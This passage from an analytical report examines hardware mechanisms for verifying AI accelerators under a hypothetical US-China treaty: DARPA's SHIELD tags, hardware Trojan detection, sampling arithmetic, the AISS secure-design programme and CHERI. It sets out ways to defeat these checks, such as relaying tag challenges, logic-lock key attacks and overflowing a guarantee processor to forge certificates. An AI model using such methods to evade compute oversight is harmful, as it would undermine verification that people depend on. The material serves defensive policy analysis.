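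SHIELD's protection here is limited because no wire connects the tag to the chip beside it. DARPA chose this arrangement so that manufacturers could add a tag without redesigning anything. A successful reading proves only that the tag is present, and the inspector has to infer that the right processor is still in the package. An accelerator's package typically holds a processor die (the piece of silicon with the circuits on it) and several stacks of memory. A state laboratory might remove the die and leave the tag in place. The heat sensor would make this harder, but the laboratory could practise on its own accelerators until it learned to keep the tag cool.

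The state might not have to separate the tag from the accelerator at all. It could move both and leave behind a dummy containing a small radio relay. When an inspector read the dummy, the relay would forward the challenge to the real tag and return its answer. The added delay shouldn't cause SHIELD's server to reject the answer, because the server already allows a second or two for the internet. A reader that timed the tag's reply very precisely could detect the relay, but SHIELD's designers were worried about dishonest parts dealers, who would gain little from such an elaborate trick.

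Repairs would cause false alarms. Soldering an accelerator to its circuit board could heat the package past 220°C, so the register would need a new sensor reading after assembly and after every repair that involved soldering. Some tags would also break without any tampering. If one in a thousand did, a register of a million accelerators would contain 1,000 tags that didn't respond. A defence buyer can discard a part whose tag has failed, but the verifier would have to decide whether each missing response was due to a fault or a theft.

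Bernstein and colleagues suggested a stronger design, with the tag's circuit built into the host chip. No one could then remove the processor and leave its identity behind, although a relay would still work. This design would require a new version of the accelerator, and recent accelerators already have secret keys on the die for remote attestation. The radio circuit's main advantage would be that it works without power, so an inspector could identify accelerators in a warehouse or shipping crate. Neither a separate tag nor a built-in one could show whether the foundry had altered the processor before anyone tagged it.

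### Reaching the tag in a data centre

The device that reads the tag has to come within half a millimetre of it, which is practical for a loose component on a workbench. In a data centre, the accelerator sits inside a server, and many of the newest have a cold plate on top, a metal block with liquid running through it. The plate blocks the short-range radio field that the tag depends on, so a technician would have to shut down the server, remove the plate to read the tag, and then refit it. Owners would resist doing this often, and each reopening would give them an opportunity to tamper.

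Placing the tag at an exposed edge of the package would help if the server left enough room for a probe, but a cheater could more easily cut the tag away because it would be farther from the processor. Alternatively, a permanent reader beside every accelerator would let the inspector check the tag without opening the server. These readers would need protection from tampering because they would spend years in the owner's building.

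### Who would hold the keys?

SRI ran its server on Amazon's commercial cloud and stored the tags' keys there. American defence contractors might accept this, but for a treaty, neither China nor the United States would accept keys held by a company in the other country.

Moving the server to a neutral country would not solve the problem. SHIELD uses the Advanced Encryption Standard, which requires both ends of the exchange to have the same secret key. Anyone who has the server's keys can therefore compute the right answer for any tag without having the tag. If the United States had them, it could load them into imitation tags that would all pass a Chinese inspector's check. An outsider would have to attack the tags one at a time to extract their keys, but a stolen copy of the server's database would reveal them all.

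The digital signatures used in GPU attestation avoid this weakness because the verifier needs only a matching public key. But signatures generally take more circuitry and energy than SHIELD's form of encryption, and a tag this small has little of either to spare.

The two states could also use SHIELD's encryption without a shared server. Each state would test every tag at the factory and privately record a list of challenges and answers, then use each pair only once in later inspections. A list of 1,000 pairs for each of a million tags would take up about 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Both states would still have to trust that the tag's manufacturer had not kept the keys. A PUF would reduce that concern because no one writes a key into the chip, but a manufacturer could still hide a way to read out the secret.

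### What a register of one million accelerators would cost

Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s implies a price of $30,000 each, so a million would be worth about $30 billion. Tagging them would cost $10,000 at SHIELD's target price, or $250,000 with 25-cent devices, and inspections would cost far more than the tags.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that each server holds eight accelerators, and that an inspector and a technician, at $100 an hour each, take one hour to open the server, read one tag or all eight, and close it. They also assume that the server is out of use for four hours, which costs $2 an hour per accelerator. The total cost is $264 per server.

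| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | One million at one cent | $10,000 once |
| Handheld readers | 100 at $1,000 | $100,000 once |
| Travel | 50 sites at $20,000 | $1 million per round |
| Reading a random sample | 3,000 accelerators, each in a different server | $0.8 million per round |
| Reading every accelerator | 125,000 servers | $33 million per round |

If 1,000 of the million accelerators had gone missing, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A thousand chips is roughly the smallest number that would matter under Baker and colleagues' threshold for large-scale AI. Four rounds of sampling a year would cost about $7 million, and the tags would account for less than 0.2% of the first year's bill. Reading every accelerator four times a year would cost about $136 million, still less than 0.5% of the hardware's value.

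Permanent readers at $50 per accelerator would cost another $50 million. Inspectors would need a full round of visits just to tag the accelerators already in use, gluing each tag to the outside of the package. A glued tag would provide no evidence of what had happened to the chip before it was attached.

Cost is therefore a weaker objection than the relay or the shared keys. SHIELD would be more useful between the packaging plant and the server factory, before anyone fits a cold plate. A mismatch there would show that someone had swapped chips in transit. At two seconds each, a million readings would take about 560 hours. The likely cheats at that stage are dealers and smugglers, who are much closer to the adversary DARPA had in mind.

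## Can a finished chip be checked for hidden changes?

SHIELD's tag could not reveal changes made at the foundry. In an AI agreement, this problem would arise first with the verification equipment itself. FlexHEG's guarantee processor, the network taps and the trusted clusters all depend on chips. China would worry that American-made chips hid a function that copies its models or disables its accelerators on command, and the United States would worry that Chinese-made chips hid a circuit that signs false reports. Making the chips in a third country would not remove these worries, because either state might have bribed or hacked the factory. Each side therefore needs a way to confirm that a finished chip contains the agreed circuits and nothing else.

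### Ways to look inside

The simplest test is to run the chip and check whether it gives the right answers. But according to Brookings (2016), even the fastest automated equipment would take many years to test everything a large modern chip can do. Manufacturers therefore test only a small fraction, and a dormant Trojan can easily go undetected.

Inspectors can also record a chip's side channels, such as its power use, and compare them with those of a "golden" chip known to be clean. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that this typically works only if the Trojan is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the design. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a Trojan of several million might escape notice. Inspectors would also have to find a golden chip, which is difficult if one suspect foundry made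 all the chips.

Delayering gives a much more direct view but destroys the chip. Technicians polish or etch away one layer at a time, photograph each with a scanning electron microscope, and compare the pictures with a golden chip or the design file. A quicker version, also destructive, removes the silicon from the back and photographs only the bottom layer, which shows the layout of the logic.

X-ray imaging can show a chip in three dimensions without anyone removing its layers, but preparing the chip may stop it from working. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) describes a tabletop instrument that requires preparation that leaves the chip inoperable. The method is non-destructive only in the sense that researchers can repeat the measurement. The most detailed X-ray images come from synchrotrons, which are large research machines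 that produce very bright X-rays.

| Method | Does the chip still work afterwards? | Reference needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | Yes | Specification | Misses dormant Trojans |
| Electrical or side-channel fingerprint | Yes | Golden chip | Misses small Trojans |
| Delayering and electron microscopy | No | Design file or golden chip | Inspectors can't use the chip they tested |
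| Tabletop X-ray | No, with current preparation | Design file or golden chip | Too coarse and slow for advanced chips |
| Synchrotron X-ray | Possibly | Design file or golden chip | Few sites have the equipment |

A match with the design file proves only that the foundry followed the file. If the designer put a backdoor in the file, the chip will still match, so two rival states would have to review the design as well as the chip.

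### DARPA's TRUST and IRIS programmes

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that untrusted factories could insert malicious circuits into military chips. DARPA responded with a programme called TRUST in Integrated Circuits. *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008), by Dean Collins, a deputy office director at DARPA, describes how it was organised. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led a red team, which played the attacker. The University of Southern California (USC) made test chips, Johns Hopkins University set the scoring rules, and contractors including Raytheon developed ways to find hidden changes. The work covered custom chips with untrusted designers, custom chips from untrusted foundries, and programmable chips.

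DARPA's *TRUST* counts any change to a chip as suspect, whether or not it looks like a Trojan. This would suit a treaty inspector, who could then report a discrepancy without having to work out its purpose. But foundries routinely make harmless changes, such as adding bits of metal to help with polishing, and the comparison has to ignore these.

*Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives the first-year targets. For a chip from an untrusted foundry, contractors had to detect 90% of the altered transistors and wrongly flag no more than one in 1,000. They had 480 hours to examine 100,000 transistors. By the third year, they had to detect 99%, with no more than one false alarm per million, and examine 50 million transistors in 120 hours. Even at one false alarm per million transistors, an H100 would produce 80,000 false alarms.

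Wilt and his co-authors assumed an adversary with the resources of a nation state, and argued that a foundry's good record is no guarantee, because an attacker may leave many designs alone and alter only the one that matters. Both points apply to a treaty. But in TRUST, a single trusted party held the design and made the measurements, whereas under a treaty each side would want to make its own measurements. The 2008 papers contain targets, but DARPA does not seem to have published the detection rates its contractors achieved.

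In IRIS (Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits), DARPA took on the harder problem of working out what a chip does from only a partial specification, without destroying the chip. USC again proposed to make the test chips, as *IRIS (Integrity and Reliability in Integrated Circuits) Test Article Generation (ITAG)* describes. One product of IRIS was an optical microscope that scans a chip with a narrow infrared laser beam. DARPA (2014) announced that SRI had delivered it to a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, where it would help identify counterfeits. Infrared light leaves the chip intact but cannot resolve the smallest features.

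IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called RAVEN that aimed to image advanced chips quickly.

### What microscopes and X-rays have found

The clearest public results on detection come from a university experiment described in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They emulated Trojans in four real chips by creating ten mismatches between each chip and its design file. Some were extra logic cells (small standard blocks of transistors), and others were cells of the wrong type. A blue team then photographed the chips from the back and used software to look for the mismatches.

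| Process | Area examined | Logic cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.1 mm² | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.8 mm² | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.1 mm² | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1.0 mm² | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The three misses were all replaced cells on the most advanced chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* re-examined the same images with a new software method that missed none of the changes and produced fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

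The same study found a problem that better software may not fix. In every process, some cells with different functions look almost identical from the back, and such pairs were most common at 28 nm. The researchers showed that an attacker could use them to build a working backdoor in a small processor. Designers can avoid the look-alike cells with little overhead if they identify them before sending the design to the foundry.

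Both experiments assumed an attacker who can only add or swap standard cells. A foundry under a state's control could do much more, including changing the chemical impurities in the silicon. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but according to *Invisible Inversions*, using it across a whole chip would probably be costly and difficult.

X-ray imaging in ordinary laboratories is improving quickly from a low base. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team from NIST and Sandia National Laboratories imaged features 160 nanometres wide in six layers of a 130-nanometre chip. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes fitting a better detector to the NIST instrument. The upgraded instrument scanned about 1,200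 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours before, and the team estimates that two hours would have been enough. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres.

Synchrotrons produce much sharper images. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) cites a resolution of 14.6 nanometres on a chip from a 22-nanometre process. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites 18.9 nanometres on a chip from a 16-nanometre process. Fonseca and colleagues cite a more recent record of 4 nanometres.

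### An accelerator is hundreds of times larger

The H100's main die covers 814 square millimetres, about 850 times the area of the 28-nanometre chip in Puschner and colleagues' experiment. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single H100, and the original software would raise some 300,000 false alarms. The real figures would be worse because TSMC makes the H100 on a 4-nanometre-class process, and its smaller features would need finer images. Halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the number of pixels.

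Several microscopes could share the work if each photographed a different H100, but then no single H100 would get a complete check. The NIST X-ray instrument is much further from being practical. Its scan covered roughly 360 square micrometres, so an H100 would take about 2,500 years at 10 hours per scan, or 500 years at two hours. The images would also be too blurred to show the smallest wires. Some newer accelerators would be even harder to check because they join two dies of about this size in one package.

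### How many chips would inspectors have to destroy?

A talk at 38C3, a 2024 hackers' congress in Germany, pointed out that no one can check a particular chip with an electron microscope and then use it. Inspectors have to destroy a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

The arithmetic is the same as for finding opened chips: if a fraction *p* of the stock is altered, *n* random tests find at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3 ÷ *p*:

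| Share of chips altered | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the sample is random. If the owner can guess which chips the inspectors will take, or can swap chips after the inspection, the calculation is invalid.

The figure of 299 tests is also correct only if the test detects every altered chip. If it detects only half of them, the inspectors need 598 tests.

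Finally, the formula assumes a very large stock of chips. If there are only 10,000 chips and 10 are altered, the required sample is about 2,600 chips instead of 2,995. The inspectors would still have to destroy more than a quarter of the stock, and a state might need only ten altered chips for one secret project.

Sampling is much easier when the foundry has altered its masks, the stencils from which it prints the circuits. Every chip made from those masks has the same change, so *p* is 1 and a good test of one chip is enough. To avoid this, the foundry would have to make a second set of masks and mix a few altered chips in with the clean ones.

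Destroying 299 H100s would cost about $9 million at $30,000 each, a small sum for two governments. Photographing them would take one microscope more than 1,000 years, even at the speed achieved on the 28-nanometre chip.

### The Pentagon moves from trusted people to data

The Pentagon first addressed this problem by controlling who made its chips. Its Trusted Foundry programme relies on accredited factories and workers with security clearances. But the Pentagon buys too few chips to persuade many manufacturers to join. A defence official quoted by MilitarySpot said that some chips from trusted foundries were two generations behind commercial ones, and that the biggest threat often came from cleared insiders.

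The department began moving to a method called quantifiable assurance in July 2020. Foundries already record large amounts of data to catch manufacturing faults, and the idea was to search those data for signs of tampering, such as an unexplained delay to one batch. The DoD Inspector General found that officials had missed a January 2021 deadline for setting up the new system. The officials blamed the pandemic, staff turnover and the difficulty of the work.

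Congress then asked for an independent review by the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, who assembled 27 experts. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reported their view that "Assurance cannot be measured or quantified", although analysts can still weigh evidence for it. The panel recommended using both approaches. The trusted foundries mainly protect secrets and assume, without checking, that normal commercial practice keeps the chips free of changes. Accreditation covered technology only down to 12 nanometres, with no plan to go further.

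In a pilot, two design teams produced three chips through two foundries, and everyone delivered the data the government had asked for. The pilot uncovered gaps in the design data and vulnerabilities that others had missed. But companies' reluctance to share proprietary data was a major barrier, and they would presumably be even more reluctant to share it with a rival government.

The panel rated wafer fabrication among the safest stages, because it would be extremely hard for an adversary to alter the process unnoticed. It considered design, packaging and testing much riskier. This judgement is reasonable if the foundry's managers are honest and the attacker is an outsider or a single employee. But managers working for the attacker can falsify the records that quantifiable assurance depends on.

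The older approach is still in use. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists two August 2026 reports on custom chips. According to the chip company Rambus, the reports require accredited suppliers unless a programme seeks a waiver, and they recommend extra checks on any work done elsewhere. They mainly cover single-die packages, which leaves out typical AI accelerators.

### A chip small enough for both sides to inspect

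Two states could avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the accelerator unchecked and trusting a much simpler chip beside it. FlexHEG uses a small, open guarantee processor for this reason.

Such a chip might look like the 65-nanometre one that Puschner and colleagues studied, which had more than half a million logic cells, enough for a small processor and some encryption circuits. The blue team found every change to that chip, with only six false alarms, using about a day of microscope time and three hours of computing.

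The two states might proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a design, and each side reviews all of it. They use no cells that look alike under the microscope.
2. A foundry makes the chips on an old process, such as 65 nanometres.
3. Each side picks its own random sample from the finished stock and takes it home.
4. Each side photographs its sample with its own microscopes and compares the pictures with the agreed design.
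5. If both are satisfied, they install the remaining chips under seals that each side can check.

At 26 hours per chip, a sample of 299 would take ten microscopes about a month. Both governments could afford that, so neither would have to trust the other's equipment or a neutral laboratory.

Changes to the silicon's impurities remain the most serious technical objection. The special imaging costs less for a small chip, so each side could use it on a few samples. Designers can also add circuits that detect Trojans, but a hostile foundry could tamper with those too.

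Speed is another limitation. A small chip made on an old process could hold keys, check signatures on updates and sign certificates, but it could not keep up with all the data passing through an H100. Either the small chip would examine only random samples of the traffic, or a faster chip would have to process most of the data, and the two sides would then need a way to trust that faster chip.

The states could also borrow FlexHEG's idea of using several manufacturers, and accept a report only if chips from two foundries, one chosen by each side, both signed it. A false report would then require Trojans in both chips. But one altered chip would be enough to leak the owner's secrets, so the owner would still need to control every connection out of the box.

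## What does built-in security cost, and did DARPA's AISS lower it?

Someone would have to design the small chip that both sides inspect, along with any security features in the accelerator itself. Those features take up space on the chip, draw power and can slow it down. Designing them also takes skills that most chip companies lack. In 2019 DARPA launched Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), a programme to automate most of this work.

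### Why small chip makers skip security

The programme's manager, Serge Leef, blamed economics for most chips' weak protection. In its launch announcement, DARPA (2019) quoted him as saying that a modern chip took six to nine months to design, and twice as long if it had to be secure. Large companies sold enough chips to pay for in-house security engineers, but medium-sized companies and start-ups mostly could not afford them.

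Adding security to a finished chip means redoing the whole design, as Ahmed, Bepary and colleagues point out in *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022). Leef (2021), in *NDIA Electronics Division Meeting with Serge Leef*, put the projected cost of designing a chip for a 5-nanometre process at more than $500 million. A start-up might need $20 million to $30 million just to show that its idea works in silicon.

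The U.S. Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) lists a smaller project, in which Idaho Scientific is developing a security-hardened processor for $7.8 million over three years. The development cost would come to $780 per processor if the Pentagon bought 10,000, or $7.80 if it were spread over a million.

NVIDIA sells accelerators in the millions and already builds a root of trust into them, so it never had the problem that AISS was meant to solve. Network taps and other specialised verification equipment would sell in much smaller numbers, so their makers would be more like the companies Leef had in mind.

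### An engine, a search and a record

AISS covered four classes of attack. Leef's slides pair each class with a defence on the chip, and some of these defences would be more useful to a treaty verifier than others:

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Planned defence | Use to a treaty verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channel | Secret keys | Reduce the chip's emissions | Protects the keys used in attestation |
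| Reverse engineering | The design | Lock or disguise the circuits | Small, and a disguised circuit is harder for two states to inspect |
| Supply chain | Profit from cloned, recycled or surplus chips | Unique identities, activation keys and a count of chips made | Supports a register of chips |
| Hardware Trojan | Control of the chip, or its secrets | Watch for odd behaviour while the chip runs | Limited, since a hostile foundry could alter the monitor too |

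DARPA wanted to gather these defences into a "security engine", a separate section of the chip with its own small processor, memory, encryption circuits and key storage. The engine would serve as the root of trust. Designers could choose which defences to include, and the owner of a finished chip could still update the engine's security rules. Leef showed three versions, based on processor designs from Arm, Synopsys and the open RISC-V standard.

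The second part of the programme was design software. An engineer would set targets for the chip's power, area, speed and security. The software would search for the best combination of parts and write it out as register-transfer level (RTL) code, a text description of a circuit that other programs turn into logic gates. Leef's slides express the goal as a score, S(*a* × performance, *b* × size, *c* × power, *d* × security), in which the engineer chooses the weights *a* to *d*.

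There can be billions of possible designs, so the software needs a quick estimate of each quality for every design it considers. In 2021 Leef considered the estimates for performance and size well understood but thought those for power and security still needed work.

The third part was a cloud system for managing chips after they were designed. DARPA (2020) said that Northrop Grumman and IBM would develop it from technology created for SHIELD. It would store each chip's keys and certificates and track the chip throughout its life. DARPA hoped to build the system on a distributed ledger, a database of which several parties hold copies. A ledger would suit a treaty better than SHIELD's single server, because neither state could secretly edit the shared record. But a ledger cannot guarantee that the first entry for a chip was true, or that the factory entered every chip it made.

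DARPA chose two teams. Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design software, worked with Arm, Boeing, three universities and UltraSoC, whose circuits monitor a chip from the inside. Northrop Grumman worked with IBM and the universities of Arkansas and Florida. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye built-in trusted computing and cyber security* put the programme at about $75 million over 48 months, in phases of 15, 18 and 15 months. Cron and Wang (2020) explain in *How Does EDA Form the Basis for Designing Secure Systems?*, written for Synopsys, that the first phase would assemble a security system, the second automate some of the work, and the third optimise the result.

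### What the teams promised and what they published

Leef's main goal was to cut the time it takes to turn a chip's overall plan into secure RTL code from one year to one week. RTL code is an early product of chip design, and AISS would not have shortened the later layout, manufacturing and testing to the same degree. Some of the publicity blurred this distinction. *Securing Chipset Design in DARPA's AISS Program* (Borza, 2020), written for Synopsys, promised a "security-hardened product" in a week. Cron and Wang more cautiously wrote of "one month, even one week".

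Synopsys (2020) also said that it would demonstrate how to optimise power, area, speed and security together, and that Boeing would supply an aerospace chip design to test the tools on. In *Arm Research Selected for DARPA Secure Silicon Program*, Goodenough hoped that Arm could use the results in two of its product lines, Corstone and CryptoIsland.

Neither team appears to have published a measured result for any of these goals. There is no public figure for how long the AISS tools take to design a chip, or public demonstration chip with measured area, power or resistance to attack. DARPA's programme page describes only the programme's aims. So does Land (2022), in *Advancing IC Design and Test Automation*, an interview with Synopsys's chief security officer dated more than two years after the contract award. The teams may have given DARPA results that it kept private, but there is no public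 evidence that AISS made secure chips cheaper or faster to design.

It is also unclear whether AISS led to commercial products. Synopsys sells software that looks for Trojans, traces where secret data can travel within a chip and simulates deliberate faults. Borza (2024), in *Security Verification of SoC Hardware*, described these tools to a NIST workshop without mentioning AISS. The tools were partly extensions of products the company already sold.

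The closest thing to a published result comes from the University of Florida, which belonged to both teams. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* describes a security engine called CITADEL and takes its list of threats from AISS. When a chip starts up, CITADEL keeps the other circuits from running while it checks the chip's identity and unlocks the parts that its designers have disguised. It also checks whether the chip's online record matches its stage of life, so a chip retrieved from a scrapyard should not start normally.

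The researchers added CITADEL to three small chip designs. It increased their area by an average of 10.5% to 17.5% and their power use by 10.9% to 17.9%. These figures come from design software, and the researchers did not manufacture a chip. They do not describe the paper as a product of AISS, and they report neither how long the design took nor how well CITADEL withstood attacks.

### The same block on a much larger chip

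An overhead of 10% or more would discourage many chip makers, but it is a poor guide to the overhead on AI accelerators. A 1 mm² security block, for example, would take up 10% of a 10 mm² chip for a household device but only 0.125% of an 800 mm² accelerator.

CITADEL shows the same effect. Its main block covered 0.76 mm² on a 45-nanometre process whichever chip it was in, so its share of the area fell as the chips got larger. The same block would take up about 0.09% of an H100's area, and less if NVIDIA shrank it to fit a newer process. The block draws about 0.09 watts, while an H100 can draw 700. CITADEL also needs a wrapper around each circuit it protects, but the wrapper adds only 0.7% to the area of an encryption circuit.

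An accelerator company would have little reason to reject a security block because of the chip area it takes up. The more serious overheads grow with the amount of data, the heat or the complexity of the chip.

**Encrypting memory.** An encryption circuit has to keep up with all the data that pass through it. *Tessera* (2026) estimates that encrypting 22.4 gigabytes of memory traffic per second, a reasonable speed for a small device, would take 0.04 mm² and 90 milliwatts on a 28-nanometre process. An H100 moves data to and from its memory about 150 times faster, at roughly 3,350 gigabytes per second. If area and power rose in proportion, encryption would take about 6 mm² and 13 watts, or 0.7% of the chip's area and 2% of its power.

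This still uses an acceptable amount of power, although about 150 times as much as CITADEL. It also only hides the data. The accelerator needs further checks to show that no one has altered the data or substituted an old copy, and these checks can use some of its memory bandwidth.

Another approach puts encryption inside the memory. *SecDDR* (2022) estimates that this would increase the power use of each memory chip with encryption circuits by 71 to 106 milliwatts, or 24% to 30%. The increase for a whole memory module would be less than 5%, because most of its chips would not need the circuits. Encrypting the traffic between accelerators would use a further 3% of computing power, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate.

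**Physical protection.** A tamper-responding enclosure is harder to build around a large, hot chip than around a small one. The chip's layout can provide some protection, for instance by routing sensitive wires where a probe cannot easily reach them. *SALSy* (2023) reports that this reduced the exposed area by 43% in one encryption circuit and 18.5% in another. Every protected design used more power than the original, according to the design software.

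Some security features have to control every processor core and the connections between them. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020) added such features to a multi-core processor, which increased circuit area by 2.5% and power use by 13.9%. For a data centre that pays for hundreds of megawatts, the extra power would matter far more than the extra area. However, the power figure comes from one small design and may not apply to accelerators.

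Factories test chips for manufacturing faults using a scan chain, a set of connections that lets a tester read and change the stored bits throughout a chip. A spy can use the same connections to read out secrets. Cron and Wang write that compressing the test data makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The makers of verification chips would face the same conflict, because whatever lets an inspector look inside a working chip might also let its owner extract the key.

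Larger designs are also harder to check before manufacture. According to Borza's 2024 slides, mathematical proofs can cover every possible case but only for limited parts of a chip, while simulations can handle the entire chip but not every case. Borza expected AI tools to help but also to raise new doubts about what they had missed. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys such tools and uses an AI accelerator as its case study.

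Redesigning a chip to add security features can also delay its launch. For NVIDIA, launching a new accelerator a month late would probably cost far more than giving up a thousandth of the chip's area. An automated design process that really took a week would therefore be valuable even to a company that could easily afford security engineers. AISS was right to try to shorten the design process, which makes the lack of published design times more frustrating.

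### Could a lock stop a factory from making secret chips?

Activation keys might help with undeclared chips. AISS included a technique called logic locking, in which designers add extra gates so that a chip produces wrong outputs until it receives a secret key. A foundry without the key could make surplus chips but could not use or sell them. If two governments jointly controlled the release of keys for AI accelerators, every working accelerator would in theory have to be listed in their register.

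Locks have a poor record against capable attackers. Ahmed and colleagues describe an attack that needs one working chip and the locked design, which a foundry can reconstruct from the layout. Software looks for an input for which two possible keys would produce different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the working chip, discards every key that produces the wrong output, and repeats until only correct keys remain. The attack can finish in a few hours even when there are very many possible keys, although on most chips the attacker also needs access to the scan chain.

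CITADEL uses a different kind of lock, but its developers expect that attackers may eventually break it too. A state that controls the chip's designer would not need to break the lock, because it could take the key from the designer or have the designer prepare a second version without a lock. Logic locking is therefore useful against a foundry that acts alone, but would be much weaker if the designer's government were cheating.

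### Would a rival state accept the score?

Power is measured in watts and area in square millimetres, but security has no natural unit. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists a plan to "define security levels and metrics" in fiscal year 2020, as part of its wider work on chip design. Two years later, Leef still listed measuring security among the challenges.

His slides include a sample specification for a chip that controls a car's doors and windows. Its overall security score is 3, with component scores of 7 for supply-chain attacks, 5 for reverse engineering, 2 for side channels and 1 for malicious hardware. The slides do not give the units or explain how the four numbers produce a 3 (their average is 3.75). The chip might be a sensible choice for a car maker worried about counterfeit parts, but a state that controlled the foundry would attack by inserting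 malicious hardware, where the chip scores lowest.

Even the separate scores would be hard to calculate. Ahmed and colleagues, who include Borza and Cron, show that a circuit's security can change when it becomes part of a larger chip. An encryption circuit may leak its key through its power use when engineers test it alone, but be safer in a finished chip, where the power use of neighbouring circuits hides the signal. Measures of a lock's strength can also conflict. A lock that produces more wrong answers hides the chip's function better, but may help an attacker eliminate wrong keys sooner.

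Other researchers had not solved the problem by the time AISS was due to end. *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (2022) discusses a tool that adds shields against probing and notes that designers could not yet directly control how much security they got for a given overhead. Borza complained in 2024 that the industry lacked standard ways to describe a chip's security to design software. *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)* (2025) still calls predicting a chip's security before manufacture "a challenging issue."

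A treaty would need more than a reliable estimate, because each state would suspect the other of choosing a formula that favoured its own chips. AISS would worsen this suspicion in one respect, because its tools can insert protections without revealing them to the engineers who use the software. Cron and Wang list this as an advantage, and an American defence contractor might agree, but a Chinese reviewer would see undocumented circuits added by an American program. Both sides would have to read everything the software produced, which is realistic only for a small chip.

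Instead of using a score, the two states could agree on a list of attacks, let each side try them on randomly chosen chips in its own laboratory, and record the time, equipment and number of chips that each successful attack required. These results would have units, but they would be incomplete. A state that found an easy way to cheat would have good reason to keep it secret, so each side could rely only on the attacks it had tried itself. If a laboratory did report a flaw, someone would have to redesign the chip before the agreement could depend on it. AISS's one-week target would be very useful for that redesign if anyone could meet it.

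## Do CHERI and Britain's Digital Security by Design make verification components harder to hack?

The owner of a verification chip could take control of it even after two states had inspected it and found every circuit as agreed. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would constantly read data that the owner supplies, such as network traffic, declarations about each job and update files. A bug in the program that reads this data could let the owner take over the processor and make it sign false certificates.

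Attestation might not reveal the takeover, because it typically measures firmware when the device loads it. If the owner hijacks the firmware later, the signed report can still list the approved version.

DARPA's SSITH programme and Britain's Digital Security by Design both funded research into processors that make such mistakes much less dangerous. The main design they share is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a set of processor extensions that check every use of memory.

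### One overflow, with and without CHERI

Most low-level software is written in C or C++, which use pointers to refer to places in memory. An ordinary pointer is just a number that holds an address, and it does not record where an object ends or whether the object still exists. A program can therefore access memory past the end of an object (a spatial error) or keep using memory it has already given up (a temporal error). *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025), a policy paper from the British science ministry (DSIT), cites research by Google and Microsoft that attributes 70% of current vulnerabilities to memory errors.

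Suppose a guarantee processor sets aside 16 bytes for a job's name, at addresses 1024 to 1039. It stores a return address at address 1040 to mark where it should continue once it has read the name. The programmer forgot to check the name's length, and the owner sends 24 bytes.

On an ordinary processor, the last eight bytes overwrite the return address. If the owner has chosen them well, the processor jumps to the code that signs certificates and skips the checks that should come first.

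A CHERI processor replaces each pointer with a "capability". On a 64-bit machine a capability has 129 bits, as Joly and Amar, in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, a set of slides from Microsoft, explain:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Address (64 bits) | Gives the current location, like an ordinary pointer |
| Bounds | Set the lowest and highest addresses that the program may reach |
| Permissions | Say whether the program may read, write or run what is there |
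| Object type | Can lock the capability so that code holding it cannot use or change it |
| Tag (1 bit) | Marks the capability as genuine |

The bounds, permissions and object type share 64 bits. The tag sits outside the memory that software can address, so no program can write a tag directly.

In the example, the program reaches the 16 bytes through a capability that covers only addresses 1024 to 1039. The processor accepts the first 16 bytes of the name, then raises an exception at the seventeenth and stops the program. The return address is also a capability. If the owner overwrote it another way, the hardware would clear its tag and the processor would not use it. Software can narrow a capability, for instance from a whole message to one field, but it cannot widen one or create one from ordinary data.

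The owner could still crash the guarantee processor at will by sending long names. The designers would need to make the accelerator stop whenever the guarantee processor stops. Otherwise, the owner could run computations unmonitored for a period after a crash.

CHERI needs help from software to prevent temporal errors. With Cornucopia, the operating system keeps freed memory out of use while it finds and removes any capabilities that still point there. Joly and Amar add that attackers can still exploit some other bugs, such as code that treats one type of object as another or reads memory before anything has been written to it.

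CHERI can also divide a program into compartments, each holding only the capabilities it needs. A guarantee processor could run the code that reads the owner's messages in a compartment without access to the signing key, so that a bug in that code would not expose the key.

### Who paid for CHERI?

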